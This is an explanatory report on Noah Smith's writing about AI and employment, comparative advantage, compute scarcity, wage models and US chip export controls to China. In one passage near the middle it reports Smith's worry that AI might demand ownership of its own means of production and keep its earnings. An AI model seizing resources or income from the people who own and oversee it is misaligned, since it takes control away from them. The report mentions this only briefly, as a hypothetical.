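# Noah Smith's Noahpinion essays on AI, 2023 to 2025: jobs, China and existential risk

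## Noah Smith and his argument that people can keep well-paid jobs

Noah Smith is an American economist who writes Noahpinion, a Substack newsletter about economics, technology and geopolitics. He earned his doctorate at the University of Michigan, taught finance at Stony Brook University and wrote a column for Bloomberg Opinion, which he left in late 2021 to blog full time. He calls the newsletter "techno-optimist" in *So, what is Noahpinion anyway?*, meaning that he expects new technology to change more than most people realise, and usually for the better. Noahpinion had about 150,000 readers in September 2023, according to .blog's *blog Featured Site* (2023), and 414,000 by late 2025, according to Smith's *Noahpinion's 2025 Year in Review* (2025).

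Smith's essays on work answer a fear he hears mostly from the people who build AI, that machines will leave most of humanity with nothing to sell. In late 2022 he addressed it in *Generative AI*, which he wrote with an OpenAI engineer who uses the name roon. Large language models (LLMs), which are trained to predict text, had begun to draft prose and computer code. Smith and roon predicted that LLMs would take over tasks within jobs without eliminating the jobs, much as machine tools had changed metalworking, because the models' skills differed so much from human ones. They could not rule out a later AI that was better at everything, and for that case they offered only a few paragraphs on comparative advantage, an old idea from trade theory. Smith developed the idea in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, published on 17 March 2024.

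### The case for mass unemployment

Smith lives in San Francisco and spends much of his time with AI engineers, founders and investors. He reports that they are certain their products will put a great many people out of work, and disagree only about whether it will be everyone. Their argument is roughly that AI companies look for things customers already pay people to do, then try to build software that does them. Each success leaves fewer tasks for people, and displaced workers compete for those that remain, which pushes down pay. Eventually, they expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of intellectual tasks people can do. AGI and capable robots together would leave no tasks for people, who would be replaced as horses were by the car and live on welfare that the owners of the machines pay for.

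History fits this account poorly. The median American earned about 50 per cent more in 2022 than in 1974, after inflation, despite steady automation. New kinds of work appeared faster than machines took over the old ones; neither "digital media marketing" nor "dance therapist" was a job in 1950. But Smith does not rest his case on this history, because his friends can reply that a machine that can learn anything can learn the new jobs too.

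So he gives them their premise. Suppose AI does become better than people at every conceivable task. Even then he thinks it possible, "perhaps even likely", that the vast majority of people will have good-paying jobs, many of them much like the jobs of 2024. Technologists who hear this tend to assume that he has not grasped how good or how cheap AI will get, or that he is clinging to some last skill that machines will never pick up. His argument needs no such skill. (The fear he was answering has not gone away. Smith (2026), in *AI keeps stubbornly refusing to take our jobs*, cited an Ipsos poll in which most Americans expected AI to compete with workers more than it complements them.)

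### Comparative advantage

Smith's argument relies on the distinction between absolute and comparative advantage, which economists first drew to explain trade between countries. Someone has an absolute advantage at a task, which Smith also calls a competitive advantage, if they are better at it than someone else. Comparative advantage depends on opportunity cost, the value of the best alternative use of the same time or resource. Whoever gives up less by doing a task has the comparative advantage at it, even if they do it worse.

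In *Is AI Taking All the Jobs?*, the economist Josh Hendrickson (2026) gives an example with two growers. With all her time, Betty can grow either 10 carrots or 5 bananas. Adam can grow 8 carrots or 2 bananas, so Betty is better at both. Then Adam discovers a technology that multiplies his output by ten, to 80 carrots or 20 bananas, which makes him far better at both. But he still gives up four carrots for each banana he grows, while Betty gives up two. If Adam grows only carrots and Betty only bananas, they produce 80 carrots and 5 bananas. If Adam grows the five bananas himself, he has time for only 60 carrots and Betty grows 10, so they produce 70 carrots and the same five bananas. The technology doesn't change who should grow what, because it raises both of Adam's outputs in the same proportion.

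Smith illustrates the argument with a venture capitalist, "Marc", who types faster than his secretary. He and roon took the example from a textbook by Greg Mankiw, who had taken it from Paul Samuelson. Marc hires the secretary anyway, because typing would take time away from his deals. Smith thinks such pairs are common in real workplaces. Somewhere in the rich world there is probably a worker who is worse than you at every job skill and still makes a decent living.

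The secretary stays employed because there is only one Marc. If he could copy himself for nothing, one copy would do the deals and another would type. Smith calls a limit that applies to one producer but not another a "producer-specific constraint". When he reposted *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* in 2026, he opened with a note that included this condition and stated the claim more narrowly.

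### Compute and the doctor's appointment

Copying software costs almost nothing, so something else has to limit what AI can do, as the length of the working day limits Marc. Smith proposes compute, the computing power needed to train and run AI. Everything an AI system does uses some compute, while human brains and muscles use none. The world's supply grows daily but is finite over any given period. Once AI can do practically everything, there are not enough chips for all its possible uses, so some of them have to be given up.

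Smith illustrates this with an example in which one unit of compute (he uses a gigaflop, but the size doesn't matter) can produce $1,000 of value doing a doctor's work for a one-hour appointment, while a human doctor produces $200. Judging by those two figures alone, anyone would hire the AI, but the same compute could produce $2,000 doing electrical engineering. Smith gives no figure for the doctor's next-best occupation, saying only that it would be worth much less than her medical work, so this report assumes $50.

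| Who does what | Value from the AI | Value from the person | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI sees the patient, the doctor does other work | $1,000 | $50 | $1,050 |
| AI does engineering, the doctor sees the patient | $2,000 | $200 | $2,200 |

The patient gets a doctor who is a fifth as good, but the economy as a whole comes out $1,150 ahead. The $50 is invented, though any figure below $1,200 would give the same ranking. Smith reaches the same result by considering opportunity cost, since using the compute for the appointment means giving up $2,000 to get $1,000.

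Smith doesn't say what the human doctor in his example earns, but a formula from Hendrickson helps answer this. People should do a task whenever *w/L < c/A*, where *w* is the wage, *L* is what the worker produces at the task, *c* is the price of a unit of compute and *A* is what that unit produces. If compute sells for the $2,000 it can earn in engineering, each dollar's worth of AI medicine costs two dollars, and the human doctor is cheaper at any wage under $400 an hour. No patient will pay her more than the $200 her hour is worth, so the value of her work limits her pay, rather than competition from AI.

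If the price of compute falls to $100 and everything else stays the same, a dollar's worth of AI medicine costs ten cents. She would then have to accept less than $20 an hour to keep practising medicine, so she would do better in the $50 job. Comparative advantage means she has work in either case, but it doesn't guarantee high pay. To support the part of his title about high pay, Smith needs two further claims, one about rich customers and one about the price of compute.

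### Rich customers and cheap chips

Smith argues that if AI makes the economy grow by 10 or 20 per cent a year, customers will soon be rich enough to spend freely on whatever work people still do. He imagines real output of $10 million a head, at which point nobody would hesitate over a $300 haircut or a $2,000 doctor's appointment. The remaining work might be medicine, hairdressing or bricklaying, but he expects it to pay well in any case.

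"Soon" is a little optimistic. American output per head was roughly $85,000 in 2024, and it would take about 26 years to reach $10 million if it grew by 20 per cent a year, or fifty years at 10 per cent. Smith also does not spell out what the prices imply about relative incomes. A hairdresser who gives 30 of those $300 haircuts a week, fifty weeks a year, takes in $450,000, which is a very good living by today's standards but less than a twentieth of average output per head in her society. So "high-paying" has to mean high by the standards of 2024, and on that reading the prediction is reasonable, provided that things like housing and energy have not become more expensive in the meantime.

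A reader, Johannes Hoefler, immediately questioned the claim about compute. He asked whether AI would get exponentially cheaper, as microchips and solar panels had, until there was so much of it that nobody needed to ration it. Smith replied with some exasperation in an update to the essay. He wrote that his critics were confusing what AI costs to run with what people give up by using it for one task instead of another. However far the running cost falls, he argued, more AI means more output and so more income, and people spend some of that income on the work AI does best. That raises the value of compute in its best uses, so using any of it for its worst ones remains as wasteful as before. As long as somebody has to choose where the AI goes, "it doesn't matter how much AI there is."

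Hendrickson reaches a similar conclusion from market prices. Each new AI agent (a system that carries out long tasks with little supervision) needs compute, so starting more of them bids up the price of compute relative to wages and leaves some tasks cheaper to give to people. This counters the common claim that a firm can simply start as many agents as it has tasks. In his account, part of the adjustment comes through wages, which fall relative to the price of compute until people are worth hiring. Smith says less about this adjustment in wages.

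Smith makes two claims in his reply, and the second is less secure. The first is that while compute is finite, using it in one place has some opportunity cost, which is close to true by definition. The second is that this opportunity cost keeps climbing "without limit" as AI produces more. That is a forecast about demand, and it holds only if people keep finding new uses for AI about as valuable as the old ones. In his example, the millionth unit of compute used for engineering would have to be worth $2,000, just like the first. This may happen, but the theory of comparative advantage doesn't guarantee it.

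### Horses, energy and chip factories

Much of the essay is about how this could go wrong, under a heading that says "possible" does not mean "guaranteed". Economists have long known that comparative advantage is only one of the forces that shape trade, and Smith cites the economist Tyler Cowen's 2013 list of its limitations. The item that scares Smith is the one about horses.

Horses had a comparative advantage too, in pulling things, but it did not save them once motor vehicles arrived. Horses took up stables on city land and the time of the people who looked after them. Their owners could now put both to more profitable use, so they sent the horses to slaughter, even though calories were getting cheaper. Being the best candidate for a job doesn't help if keeping you alive uses up a resource that your competitor's owner wants more.

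People and AI both need energy. People don't need compute, but they need fuel, electricity and food, and data centres need a great deal of power. If turning energy into compute were easy, AI's owners could bid up the price of energy until ordinary people could not afford to eat, and Smith grants that it "could make economic sense" to starve them. He points to two precedents. Agribusiness takes most of the water in the Colorado River, sometimes leaving less for nearby households. In India in the late 1800s, growing cash crops for distant buyers probably worsened a famine that killed millions.

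Smith has two reasons for thinking it will not come to this. One is that governments would step in, either by capping the resources AI may use or by taxing its owners. He can imagine a few owners overthrowing those governments with robot armies, but he thinks it unlikely. This part of his argument rests on a prediction about politics rather than on comparative advantage, and it is much harder to be confident about. The government of India, for example, did not intervene effectively in the 1800s.

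The other reason is that energy may never be the bottleneck. Rock's Law, a rule of thumb in the chip industry, holds that the cost of a semiconductor factory doubles every four years, or 32-fold in twenty. Energy prices have not changed much over the long run, so something else must be driving up the cost, and it could not be taken from households to make more chips. If those other bottlenecks persist, compute will stay scarce without depriving households of resources, and people might keep a high standard of living without government help.

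The rising price of chip factories is decent evidence that chips take much more than electricity to make, but poor evidence that compute is becoming scarcer. Calculations have become vastly cheaper over the same decades in which factories became more expensive, because each generation of factories has made chips with many more transistors. This is compatible with Smith's argument, since his reply to Hoefler allows running costs to fall to any level, but it makes the argument depend more on demand.

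### What still worried him

Smith expects trouble over inequality even if nearly everyone keeps a job at slightly better pay. He doubts that doctors and hairdressers will be content with a 10 per cent raise while Sam Altman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and a handful of others become "quadrillionaires". AI might well reduce the premium people earn for their skills and increase the returns to whoever owns the chips and models. He thinks those owners could end up richer than the robber barons of the Gilded Age.

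He also worries that comparative advantage could shift quickly. He learned from the decline of the American Rust Belt and from the China Shock, the flood of Chinese imports, that workers and companies adapt much more slowly than economists assume in their models. In his example, AI does the work of doctors for a decade, then compute becomes too valuable elsewhere and hospitals need human doctors again, but by then the medical schools have withered.

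His own example shows how easily this could happen. If the AI's engineering were worth $800 instead of $2,000, the best arrangement would have the AI work as the doctor, for a total of $1,050 against $1,000, and the human doctor would drop from work worth $200 to work worth $50. A change in the value of electrical engineering would cost her most of her income, even though she had become no worse at medicine and the AI no better. However diligent she was, she could not have seen it coming. Smith also refers readers to a formal model by the economists Korinek and Suh, in which wages across the whole economy drop much further at the moment machines take over the last human task.

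Smith spends only a few sentences on the third worry, that AI "will successfully demand ownership of its own means of production." He meant something more like a change in ownership than machines killing people, a prospect he still rated as very remote in December 2025, as Shapira recalls in *This Top Economist's P(Doom) Just Shot Up 10x!*. Throughout the essay, Smith assumes that people own the AI and therefore receive its profits, which some of them spend on doctors and haircuts. An AI that kept its own earnings would not need those services.

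## Objections to the jobs argument, and the employment data

Smith's more careful critics accept comparative advantage and grant his assumption that people will go on owning AI, but they dispute that wages will be enough to live on. A commenter on *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless*, a post by the economics blogger Maxwell Tabarrok, objected that comparative advantage guaranteed him work but not enough to eat. Tabarrok (2025) reports in *What About The Horses?* that the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz made much the same point, that human labour could keep some value and still be worth less than it costs to keep a human alive.

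### What the doctor can charge

Smith's example of a doctor's appointment shows how that could happen, though the calculation is this report's own. An appointment with the AI uses one unit of compute and is worth $1,000 to the patient, while one with a human doctor is worth $200. If a unit of compute rents for *m* dollars, a patient who hires the AI comes out $1,000 − *m* ahead, and one who pays a human *w* dollars comes out $200 − *w* ahead. So the human gets the work only if *w* is no more than *m* − 800. She also can't charge more than $200, because an appointment with her is worth only that much to the patient.

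| Rent for a unit of compute | Patient's gain from hiring the AI | Most the human doctor can charge |
|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | a loss of $1,000 | $200 |
| $1,000 | $0 | $200 |
| $900 | $100 | $100 |
| $850 | $150 | $50 |
| $800 | $200 | $0 |

In Smith's example, compute earns $2,000 in engineering, and at that rent the doctor is safe. Her income would stay the same if the rent fell to $1,000, but a further fall to $800 would leave her earning nothing from medicine. Below $850 she would do better in the $50 job, assuming AI hasn't pushed down the pay there too.

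Hendrickson's rule would let her charge more, up to $160 when compute rents for $800. It assumes that five hours of her work can replace one hour of the AI's, but a patient with a single appointment can't make that trade. Which version is closer to the truth depends on whether five weaker workers can replace a better one, which is possible in typing but not in surgery.

Her pay therefore depends on the rent for compute, which Smith expects to stay high because people will keep finding valuable uses for AI. Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* likewise assumes that demand for compute will grow faster than its unit cost falls.

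### Farmland or chip factories

If the rent on compute is high, the danger is instead that data centres will outbid the doctor for the resources she needs. Suppose the food, land and electricity behind one hour of her work could supply 0.2 units of compute. At $2,000 a unit, that compute would earn $400, twice the $200 her appointment is worth, so the owners of the land and the power station would rather sell to a data centre. She could outbid it only if the same resources yielded less than 0.1 units. That limit falls as AI becomes more valuable, dropping to 0.05 units at a rent of $4,000.

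Smith heard this objection within days of publishing his essay. Steve Newman, who writes a blog about AI, reproduces their emails of 21 to 28 March 2024 in *Conversation with Noah Smith*. Newman asked Smith to imagine a planetary overlord who cared only about material wealth. He questioned why the overlord would feed and house inefficient human workers when a farm robot could clear land for a chip factory and a field could hold solar panels. Newman granted that compute is finite at any given moment, but he expected that over a longer period the overlord would put every spare resource into making more of it.

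Smith did not dispute the logic. He compared it to the classroom case in which one person owns everything from birth and everyone else starves. He wrote that his argument depended on a limit to how much compute anyone can build, and he didn't know whether that limit would last. He also partly conceded a point about Rock's Law, which he had used in the essay to argue that chips would stay hard to make. He replied "Yep" when Newman suggested that companies would keep building the previous generation of chip factories if the next one became too expensive.

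His remedy was to limit the electricity that data centres can use, which he called the "one simple super-regulation" that would stop AI from crowding people out. He also liked the idea of nationalising natural resources and paying the proceeds to the public, as the Alaska Permanent Fund does. By the end of the exchange, Newman and Smith had agreed on four points:

1. If some natural constraint limits how efficiently resources can go into making more AI, comparative advantage applies and people should have plenty of work.
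2. An artificial constraint, such as a limit on data centres' energy, would have the same result.
3. A society could instead share out the wealth. People might not find conventional jobs, but they wouldn't need them.
4. If none of this happens, some part of the population, potentially a large one, will end up destitute. This should be quite avoidable.

Smith added that the fourth point applies only if AI replaces human skills across the board. Newman did not expect a serious natural constraint to arise. They still disagreed about how cheaply companies can turn land and energy into compute, an engineering question that trade theory cannot settle.

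In the preface to the 2026 repost, Smith writes that he had only called good jobs possible, and that constraints specific to AI were one reason they might survive. He had set out that condition in the original essay and repeated it to Newman the same month, so the preface is less of a retreat than it may seem. His view of what governments should do changed more. In 2024 he thought it an open question whether they would need to intervene at all. By 2026 he was presenting the essay as a case for some legal limit on data centres, though perhaps not the hard cap that Senator Bernie Sanders advocates.

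The preface still goes too far when Smith writes that, given such constraints, comparative advantage "will make sure humans still have good jobs". The doctor's shrinking fee shows that compute has to be scarce enough to keep its rent high, not just finite. A tight limit on data centres could achieve this, and it would also stop their owners from buying up the farmland. But whatever the additional AI would have produced would be lost.

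### People and horses

Tabarrok is more optimistic, and he answers the example of the horses, which frightened Smith. He argues that engines were about 100 times better than horses at everything horses did. That made the two nearly perfect substitutes, meaning that one could replace the other at the same rate in every task, and it left horses with nothing to specialise in. But AI's lead over people varies enormously from task to task, and labour economists find that even workers with and without degrees are far from perfect substitutes. More AI should therefore let people concentrate on the work where its lead is smallest, and produce more than before.

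People can also use new technology, whereas a horse can't drive a tractor. And people own the AI, so they will spend some of the income from it on things that other people make. The owners of the first cars and tractors didn't spend the money they saved on more work from horses.

Tabarrok admits none of this is proof. People could produce more and still earn less if AI made their products so abundant that prices fell faster than output rose. He would worry if robots improved quickly while AI's raw intelligence stagnated, because AI's lead over people would then become more even across tasks. He would also worry if everyone spent their time in virtual reality and their money on status goods that only AI could make.

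Smith's reply is a good answer to people who think human labour will be useless, but a weaker answer to Newman. A worker who specialises perfectly still has to outbid data centre operators for land and electricity, and she may not own any AI.

### What formal models imply about wages

Korinek and Suh (2024) work out the wage question more carefully than either side did in these blog posts. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, they divide human work into tiny, unchanging tasks and rank them by how much computation a machine would need to do them. In their model, machines can do every task up to a certain level of complexity, and that level rises exponentially. A unit of capital does exactly as much as a unit of labour on tasks below that level, while only people can do the tasks above it. The tasks are complements, so a shortage of one limits how much the others can add to output.

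As long as enough tasks need people, labour is scarce and earns more than capital. With *K* units of capital and *L* units of labour, that advantage disappears once machines can do a share *K*/(*K* + *L*) of all tasks. In one illustration, there is ten times as much capital as labour, so the threshold is about 91 per cent. Wages rise steeply until machines can do around 80 per cent of tasks, then drop by about 85 per cent. By the end, output is eleven times its level before automation and the wage is exactly where it started.

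That illustration holds capital fixed. If people save and invest, wages can hold up for longer, and may even rise forever if the supply of very complex tasks never runs out. But if the complexity of human work has a limit, machines eventually reach it, and wages collapse however much people save. Scarce inputs such as minerals hurt workers, while automated research helps them by raising the returns to both labour and capital. Korinek and Suh also find that compute may earn very high returns at first, perhaps for a long time, until investors have built enough of it to bring the return down to that of any other capital. That fall would hurt the doctor, who needs the rent on compute to stay high.

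Smith, who had pointed his readers to this model, took the collapse at the last task to be sudden but only partial, so that people would lose the premium on their skills without becoming obsolete. That is a fair reading, except that in the illustration with fixed capital, the drop begins while machines still can't do about a sixth of the tasks. But it is hard to reconcile with his headline, because Smith's doctor lives in a world where AI can already do everything, which in this model is the world after the collapse. Jobs like hers may be plentiful there, but they pay well only if something else, such as faster innovation, has raised everyone's income.

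A newer model gives a less pessimistic result on that point. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) assumes that AI can do any work given enough compute, and that the supply of compute grows without end. He separates "bottleneck" work, which has to expand for the economy to keep growing, from "supplementary" work, which doesn't have to. Energy production is probably bottleneck work, and hospitality is probably supplementary.

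Restrepo explains why people can't simply keep the bottleneck work in which they have a comparative advantage. Suppose engineering and medicine were both bottlenecks, and AI did all the engineering and people did all the medicine. Engineering would grow with the number of chips while the supply of medicine stayed fixed, so eventually it would be worth moving some compute into medicine. AI therefore ends up doing every kind of bottleneck work, whether or not people do some of it too. This is consistent with trade theory, in which a country much larger than its partner can make both goods itself and set their relative price.

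From then on, nobody earns more than the cost of the compute that would replace them. Wages stop growing with the economy, and labour's share of income heads towards zero. Yet workers as a group earn at least as much as they did before AGI, since they could always have gone on working without it. So Restrepo supports Smith if "high-paying" means high by 2024 standards, but doesn't support his suggestion that people might earn more and more as society gets richer. Workers also lose that guarantee of pre-AGI earnings if they compete with AI for some other scarce resource, such as land, which was Newman's point.

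Two later papers vary these assumptions. In *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025), physical tasks can need far more compute than mental ones, so people may keep doing them for a very long time, or indefinitely if compute stops growing. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), wages stagnate when tasks are complements. The economy shifts towards the work for which AI has little data, which is the work people do, and AI then learns from the data their work produces.

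### Employment since ChatGPT

Current employment data can't show which of these models is right, because AI does not yet do everything better than people. In Korinek and Suh's illustration, wages rise until machines can do four fifths of all tasks, so the labour market would look healthy before a collapse. Job losses now wouldn't refute Smith either, since he expects the adjustment to be painful. The data can help answer the narrower question of whether AI has already started to put particular groups out of work.

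Smith wrote in *Stop pretending you know what AI does to the economy* (20 July 2025) that AI had not yet done detectable harm to the American job market and that every alarm so far had been false, though he allowed that this could change soon. The latest alarm was about recent graduates, who were finding it harder to get work.

He returned to the subject that autumn in *AI and jobs, again*. By then Sarah Eckhardt and Nathan Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, had compared unemployment among workers with more and less AI exposure. Exposure means how much of a worker's job AI could do or assist. With three of their five measures of exposure, including the one they preferred, they found no detectable difference. With the other two they found a gap of only 0.2 or 0.3 percentage points.

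Three Stanford economists, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), reached a very different result almost immediately in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, first released in August 2025. They use records from the payroll company ADP to follow the same firms, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers, every month from January 2021, and sort occupations into five groups by exposure to AI. In the first version, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations fell by 6 per cent between late 2022 and July 2025, while employment of older workers grew by 6 to 9 per cent.

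Smith thinks highly of Brynjolfsson but was suspicious of the finding. He could see why a software company with new AI tools might hire fewer 22-year-olds, but not why it would hire more 40-year-olds. He argued that some group of workers does badly in any three-year period, and that it is easy to pick that group afterwards and blame AI. He also found it odd that wages hadn't slowed even for the most exposed workers, since weaker demand for their labour should have reduced their pay. And the study relied mainly on one of the two exposure measures with which Eckhardt and Goldschlag had found an effect, so he wanted to see results using the other measures.

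Smith added to his post an explanation for the older workers from the economist Joshua Gans. Gans suggested that AI might replace what people learn in formal education, which is all that new graduates have to offer, and make experience more valuable.

The August 2026 revision fits that explanation fairly well. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that between November 2022 and June 2026 employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed groups was therefore about 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The same calculation gives 15 per cent for July 2025. Employers had mostly hired fewer young people rather than letting more go. Employment fell in occupations where people use AI mainly to automate tasks, but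 was flat or rising, especially for experienced workers, where people use it mainly to help with their work.

Smith was right about the labour market as a whole. Employment across the sample grew by about 6 per cent, and by about 4 per cent even in the most exposed occupations, so the economists found no widespread displacement. His suspicion that they had picked out an unlucky group now looks less likely, because the gap kept widening for almost another year. It also appears with other measures of exposure, including the one Eckhardt and Goldschlag preferred. The puzzle about wages remains. In *No Widespread Displacement* (2026), their summary of the revision, Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that base pay has still not adjusted much, though their figures leave out bonuses and shares. Employers may find it easier to leave a vacancy open than to cut salaries.

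It is harder to know whether AI caused the gap. Young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by about 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjust for the share of graduates in each occupation, the difference halves to about 9 points. Adjusting for interest rates and remote work as well leaves 8 points, an estimate too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Graduates may be struggling for reasons unrelated to AI. But if Gans is right that AI devalues what they learned at university, adjusting for education removes part of the effect the economists want to measure. More and less exposed occupations had also begun to diverge before ChatGPT, particularly around the pandemic. The gap is also wider in ADP's records than in national surveys. The economists present the gap as an early warning and do not claim that AI caused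 it.

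## AI in the contest between the United States and China

The limit on data centres that Smith favours for the sake of workers would bind only American companies, but he also wants the United States to slow China down. Since at least September 2023 he has defended American controls on exports to China of advanced chips and the machines that make them, mainly for military reasons.

### Better weapons against more weapons

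Smith thinks China could beat the United States in any long conventional war, because Chinese factories can replace what is lost and American factories can't. In *How we'll know if Trump is going to sell America out to China* (December 2024), he wrote that tariffs and industrial policy probably couldn't close that gap, so America needed better weapons to make up for having fewer. He saw the American lead in chips as the source of those better weapons, since chips go into everything from missiles to fighter jets.

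He explained how this works in Cognitive Revolution's *US-China Relations*, a podcast interview with Nathan Labenz in late January 2025. The force of an explosion fades so quickly with distance that accuracy matters more than size. Drones are accurate, but an enemy can jam the radio link between a drone and its pilot. A drone that finds targets with its own computer vision doesn't need the link, but it needs a good chip. Smith expects swarms of these drones to fight each other, and the side with better chips to have an advantage.

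The drones that armies use today don't fit this argument very well. In *How Chinese drones could defeat America* (June 2025), Smith described how Ukraine hid small battery-powered drones in trucks, sent them across Russia and blew up bombers on their airfields. Such a drone costs between a few hundred and a few thousand dollars, while an F-22 fighter cost about $350 million. It is made of plastic parts, electric motors, a lithium-ion battery and some older kinds of chip. America can still make the chips, but China dominates the rest, with 77 per cent of the world's battery-making capacity in 2022 and most of the rare earths that go into the motors' magnets. In October 2025 China imposed strict export controls of its own on rare earths, as Smith recounted in *America could win this trade war if it wanted to* (2025).

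So restrictions on advanced chips do little to limit drones, which Smith says cause about 70 per cent of casualties in Ukraine. The restrictions help only if the next generation of weapons needs better chips. Smith's remedy for today's drones is industrial policy. In *Why every country needs to master the Electric Tech Stack* (September 2025), he urged governments to promote batteries, electric motors and power electronics. He thinks AI will need these industries too, because solar and wind are the cheapest ways to power data centres but need batteries for when they produce little.

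Smith has also worried that AI could strengthen dictatorships at home. In *The Super-Scary Theory of the 21st Century*, a 2020 essay he reposted in late 2023, he suggested that social media might destabilise democracies while AI let authoritarian governments watch everyone. His main example was Xinjiang, where police track Uighurs with face-recognition cameras and compulsory phone apps. He wrote that he neither believed the theory nor fully disbelieved it, and noted that the political scientist Henry Farrell doubted AI was powerful enough. *A theory of information, by Noah Smith* (Cowen, 2024) quoted a later version, in which free societies do better when information is hard to get, because they gather more of it, but waste resources fighting over it once it is easy to get. Neither version adds much to the case for export controls, since China had built its system in Xinjiang before the broad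 controls began in October 2022.

### Buying time

*Who's afraid of the Huawei Mate 60 Pro?* (September 2023) sets out what Smith expected of the controls. Huawei, the main target of the American restrictions, had just released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor, the most advanced that any Chinese company had made. The United States had kept China from buying the Dutch company ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which can print circuits that fine in one exposure. SMIC, Huawei's Chinese supplier, used older machines and repeated the exposure four times or more, which takes more machines and spoils more chips.

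*China AI & Semiconductors Rise* (Patel, Ahmad and Xie 2023), published by SemiAnalysis, concluded that the export controls were failing. Smith thought people had expected too much of them. The Soviet Union copied the best American chips during the Cold War but could never make them reliably in large batches. Smith argued that if Chinese companies reach each new generation late, they will lose customers, and with them the revenue and feedback that would help them catch up. He used the article's list of loopholes as a guide to what Washington should close next. He called his argument "probabilistic, not a law of the Universe," and admitted that old chips might turn out to be good enough for China's military.

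Smith values a delay because he thinks the danger of war is temporary. He told Labenz he wanted ten years of deterrence, after which Xi Jinping would be about 80 and perhaps near the end of his rule. He compared this to the Cold War, when the Soviet Union became less aggressive after Stalin's death. Labenz objected that China has less to lose by attacking Taiwan if it can't buy the chips made there, and that open American plans for AI supremacy give it a reason to hurry. Smith said Labenz might be right, and that he didn't understand the technology well enough to judge. This leaves his argument incomplete, because it depends on the policy deterring war more than it provokes it.

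Smith's evidence that the controls work comes mostly from Chinese chip factories. In December 2024 he pointed out that SMIC had delayed its 5-nanometre chips until at least 2026 and that too many of its 7-nanometre chips were defective. He also cited the closure of more than 22,000 Chinese semiconductor companies in five years, which is weaker evidence, since more than half of that period came before October 2022. A year later he was unimpressed by reports that Chinese scientists had built a prototype EUV machine, which produced the right kind of light but no working chips. The government wanted chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. Even the later date falls within the ten years that Smith wants to gain.

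### From DeepSeek to the H200

DeepSeek, a Chinese company that grew out of a hedge fund, released its R1 model in January 2025. It was about as good as the leading American models and cheaper to make. Smith told Labenz in an interview about a week later that he didn't see R1 as a threat. He was enthusiastic about the controls on chipmaking equipment but dismissed the ban on selling China finished chips as "cosmetic". He said that if he had been in charge, he would have "kept selling them all possible chips" and restricted only the tools, software and expertise needed to make them.

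Smith told Labenz that he would write about DeepSeek later that day, and the essay he published on Noahpinion took a different position on chips. He argued that no company can keep large language models to itself, because talent, data and algorithms all spread, partly through distillation, in which one model is trained on another's answers. He therefore rejected Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 call for American labs to guard their secrets much more closely. He argued that American companies that hid their methods would fall behind Chinese companies that shared theirs. Smith concluded that any American edge would have to come from export controls and "the hoarding of AI hardware".

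The Trump administration was moving the other way. Phenomenal World (2025) reports that it blocked sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules, then dropped the ban after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied the president. Smith later described the episode as a rumoured sale from which the administration backed off, omitting that it then dropped the ban. In December 2025 Trump announced he would allow sales of the H200, which is almost six times as powerful as the H20.

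Smith attacked the decision in *America's chip export controls are working* (2 January 2026). He relied on estimates from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that with no exports and no smuggling, the United States would gain 21 to 49 times as much AI compute as China from chips produced in 2026. Unrestricted H200 sales would cut that to between 1.2 and 6.7 times. A year earlier, Smith would have supported selling the chips, but he now believed that a shortage of compute was the main reason Chinese models were worse, and that selling them the chips would make a third world war "a bit more likely".

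Smith's view of language models changed. In January 2025 he told Labenz that he had no idea how they would affect the military balance, and that the chips he cared about were those on board drones. The H200 is a data-centre chip, so restricting it helps only if the models it trains and runs are useful in war. In 2026 Smith still didn't know how armies would use language models, though he suggested hacking and coordinating drone swarms as possibilities. But he argued that Chinese leaders would hesitate to attack a country with a clear lead in such a versatile technology, since they couldn't rule out some decisive use of it. This is plausible but hard to test, and it depends on what a few people in Beijing believe.

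*Scoring the Jensen-Dwarkesh debate*, published on 29 April 2026, discusses an argument between Huang and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. By then Smith had a more concrete example in Anthropic's new Mythos model, whose reportedly superior hacking abilities could make it a powerful weapon. He still wrote that the case for keeping a lead was coherent but "relies on a lot of assumptions".

### Whether the controls backfire

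John Villasenor argued in Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) that the controls may be speeding up China's progress by forcing its engineers to use limited resources more efficiently. Angela Zhang made the same argument in the Financial Times. Smith answered both by name. He thought DeepSeek had probably developed its models before the controls became effective. He quoted Lennart Heim and Sihao Huang, who date the real restrictions on AI chips to October 2023 and expect them to have an effect when Chinese data centres need replacing or expanding. DeepSeek's founder had complained about the chip embargo and said his company needed four times as much computing power to match the best results elsewhere.

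Smith's other reply is that China would try to build its own chip industry anyway, and that its government would not complain so loudly about controls that helped it. The first point is convincing, since Chinese self-sufficiency had been official policy for years. The second is weaker, because controls can hurt China now and still give its chipmakers customers they would otherwise have lost to Nvidia. The National Interest's *Washington's Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China's Growing Strength* (2025), which also opposes the H200 deal, asserts that China doesn't want the chips. Smith answers that Chinese AI companies buy from both Huawei and Nvidia. But he also quotes Dmitri Alperovitch, who expects Beijing to limit Nvidia imports to protect demand for Huawei's chips. If it does, the American lead will shrink by less than the most alarming estimate.

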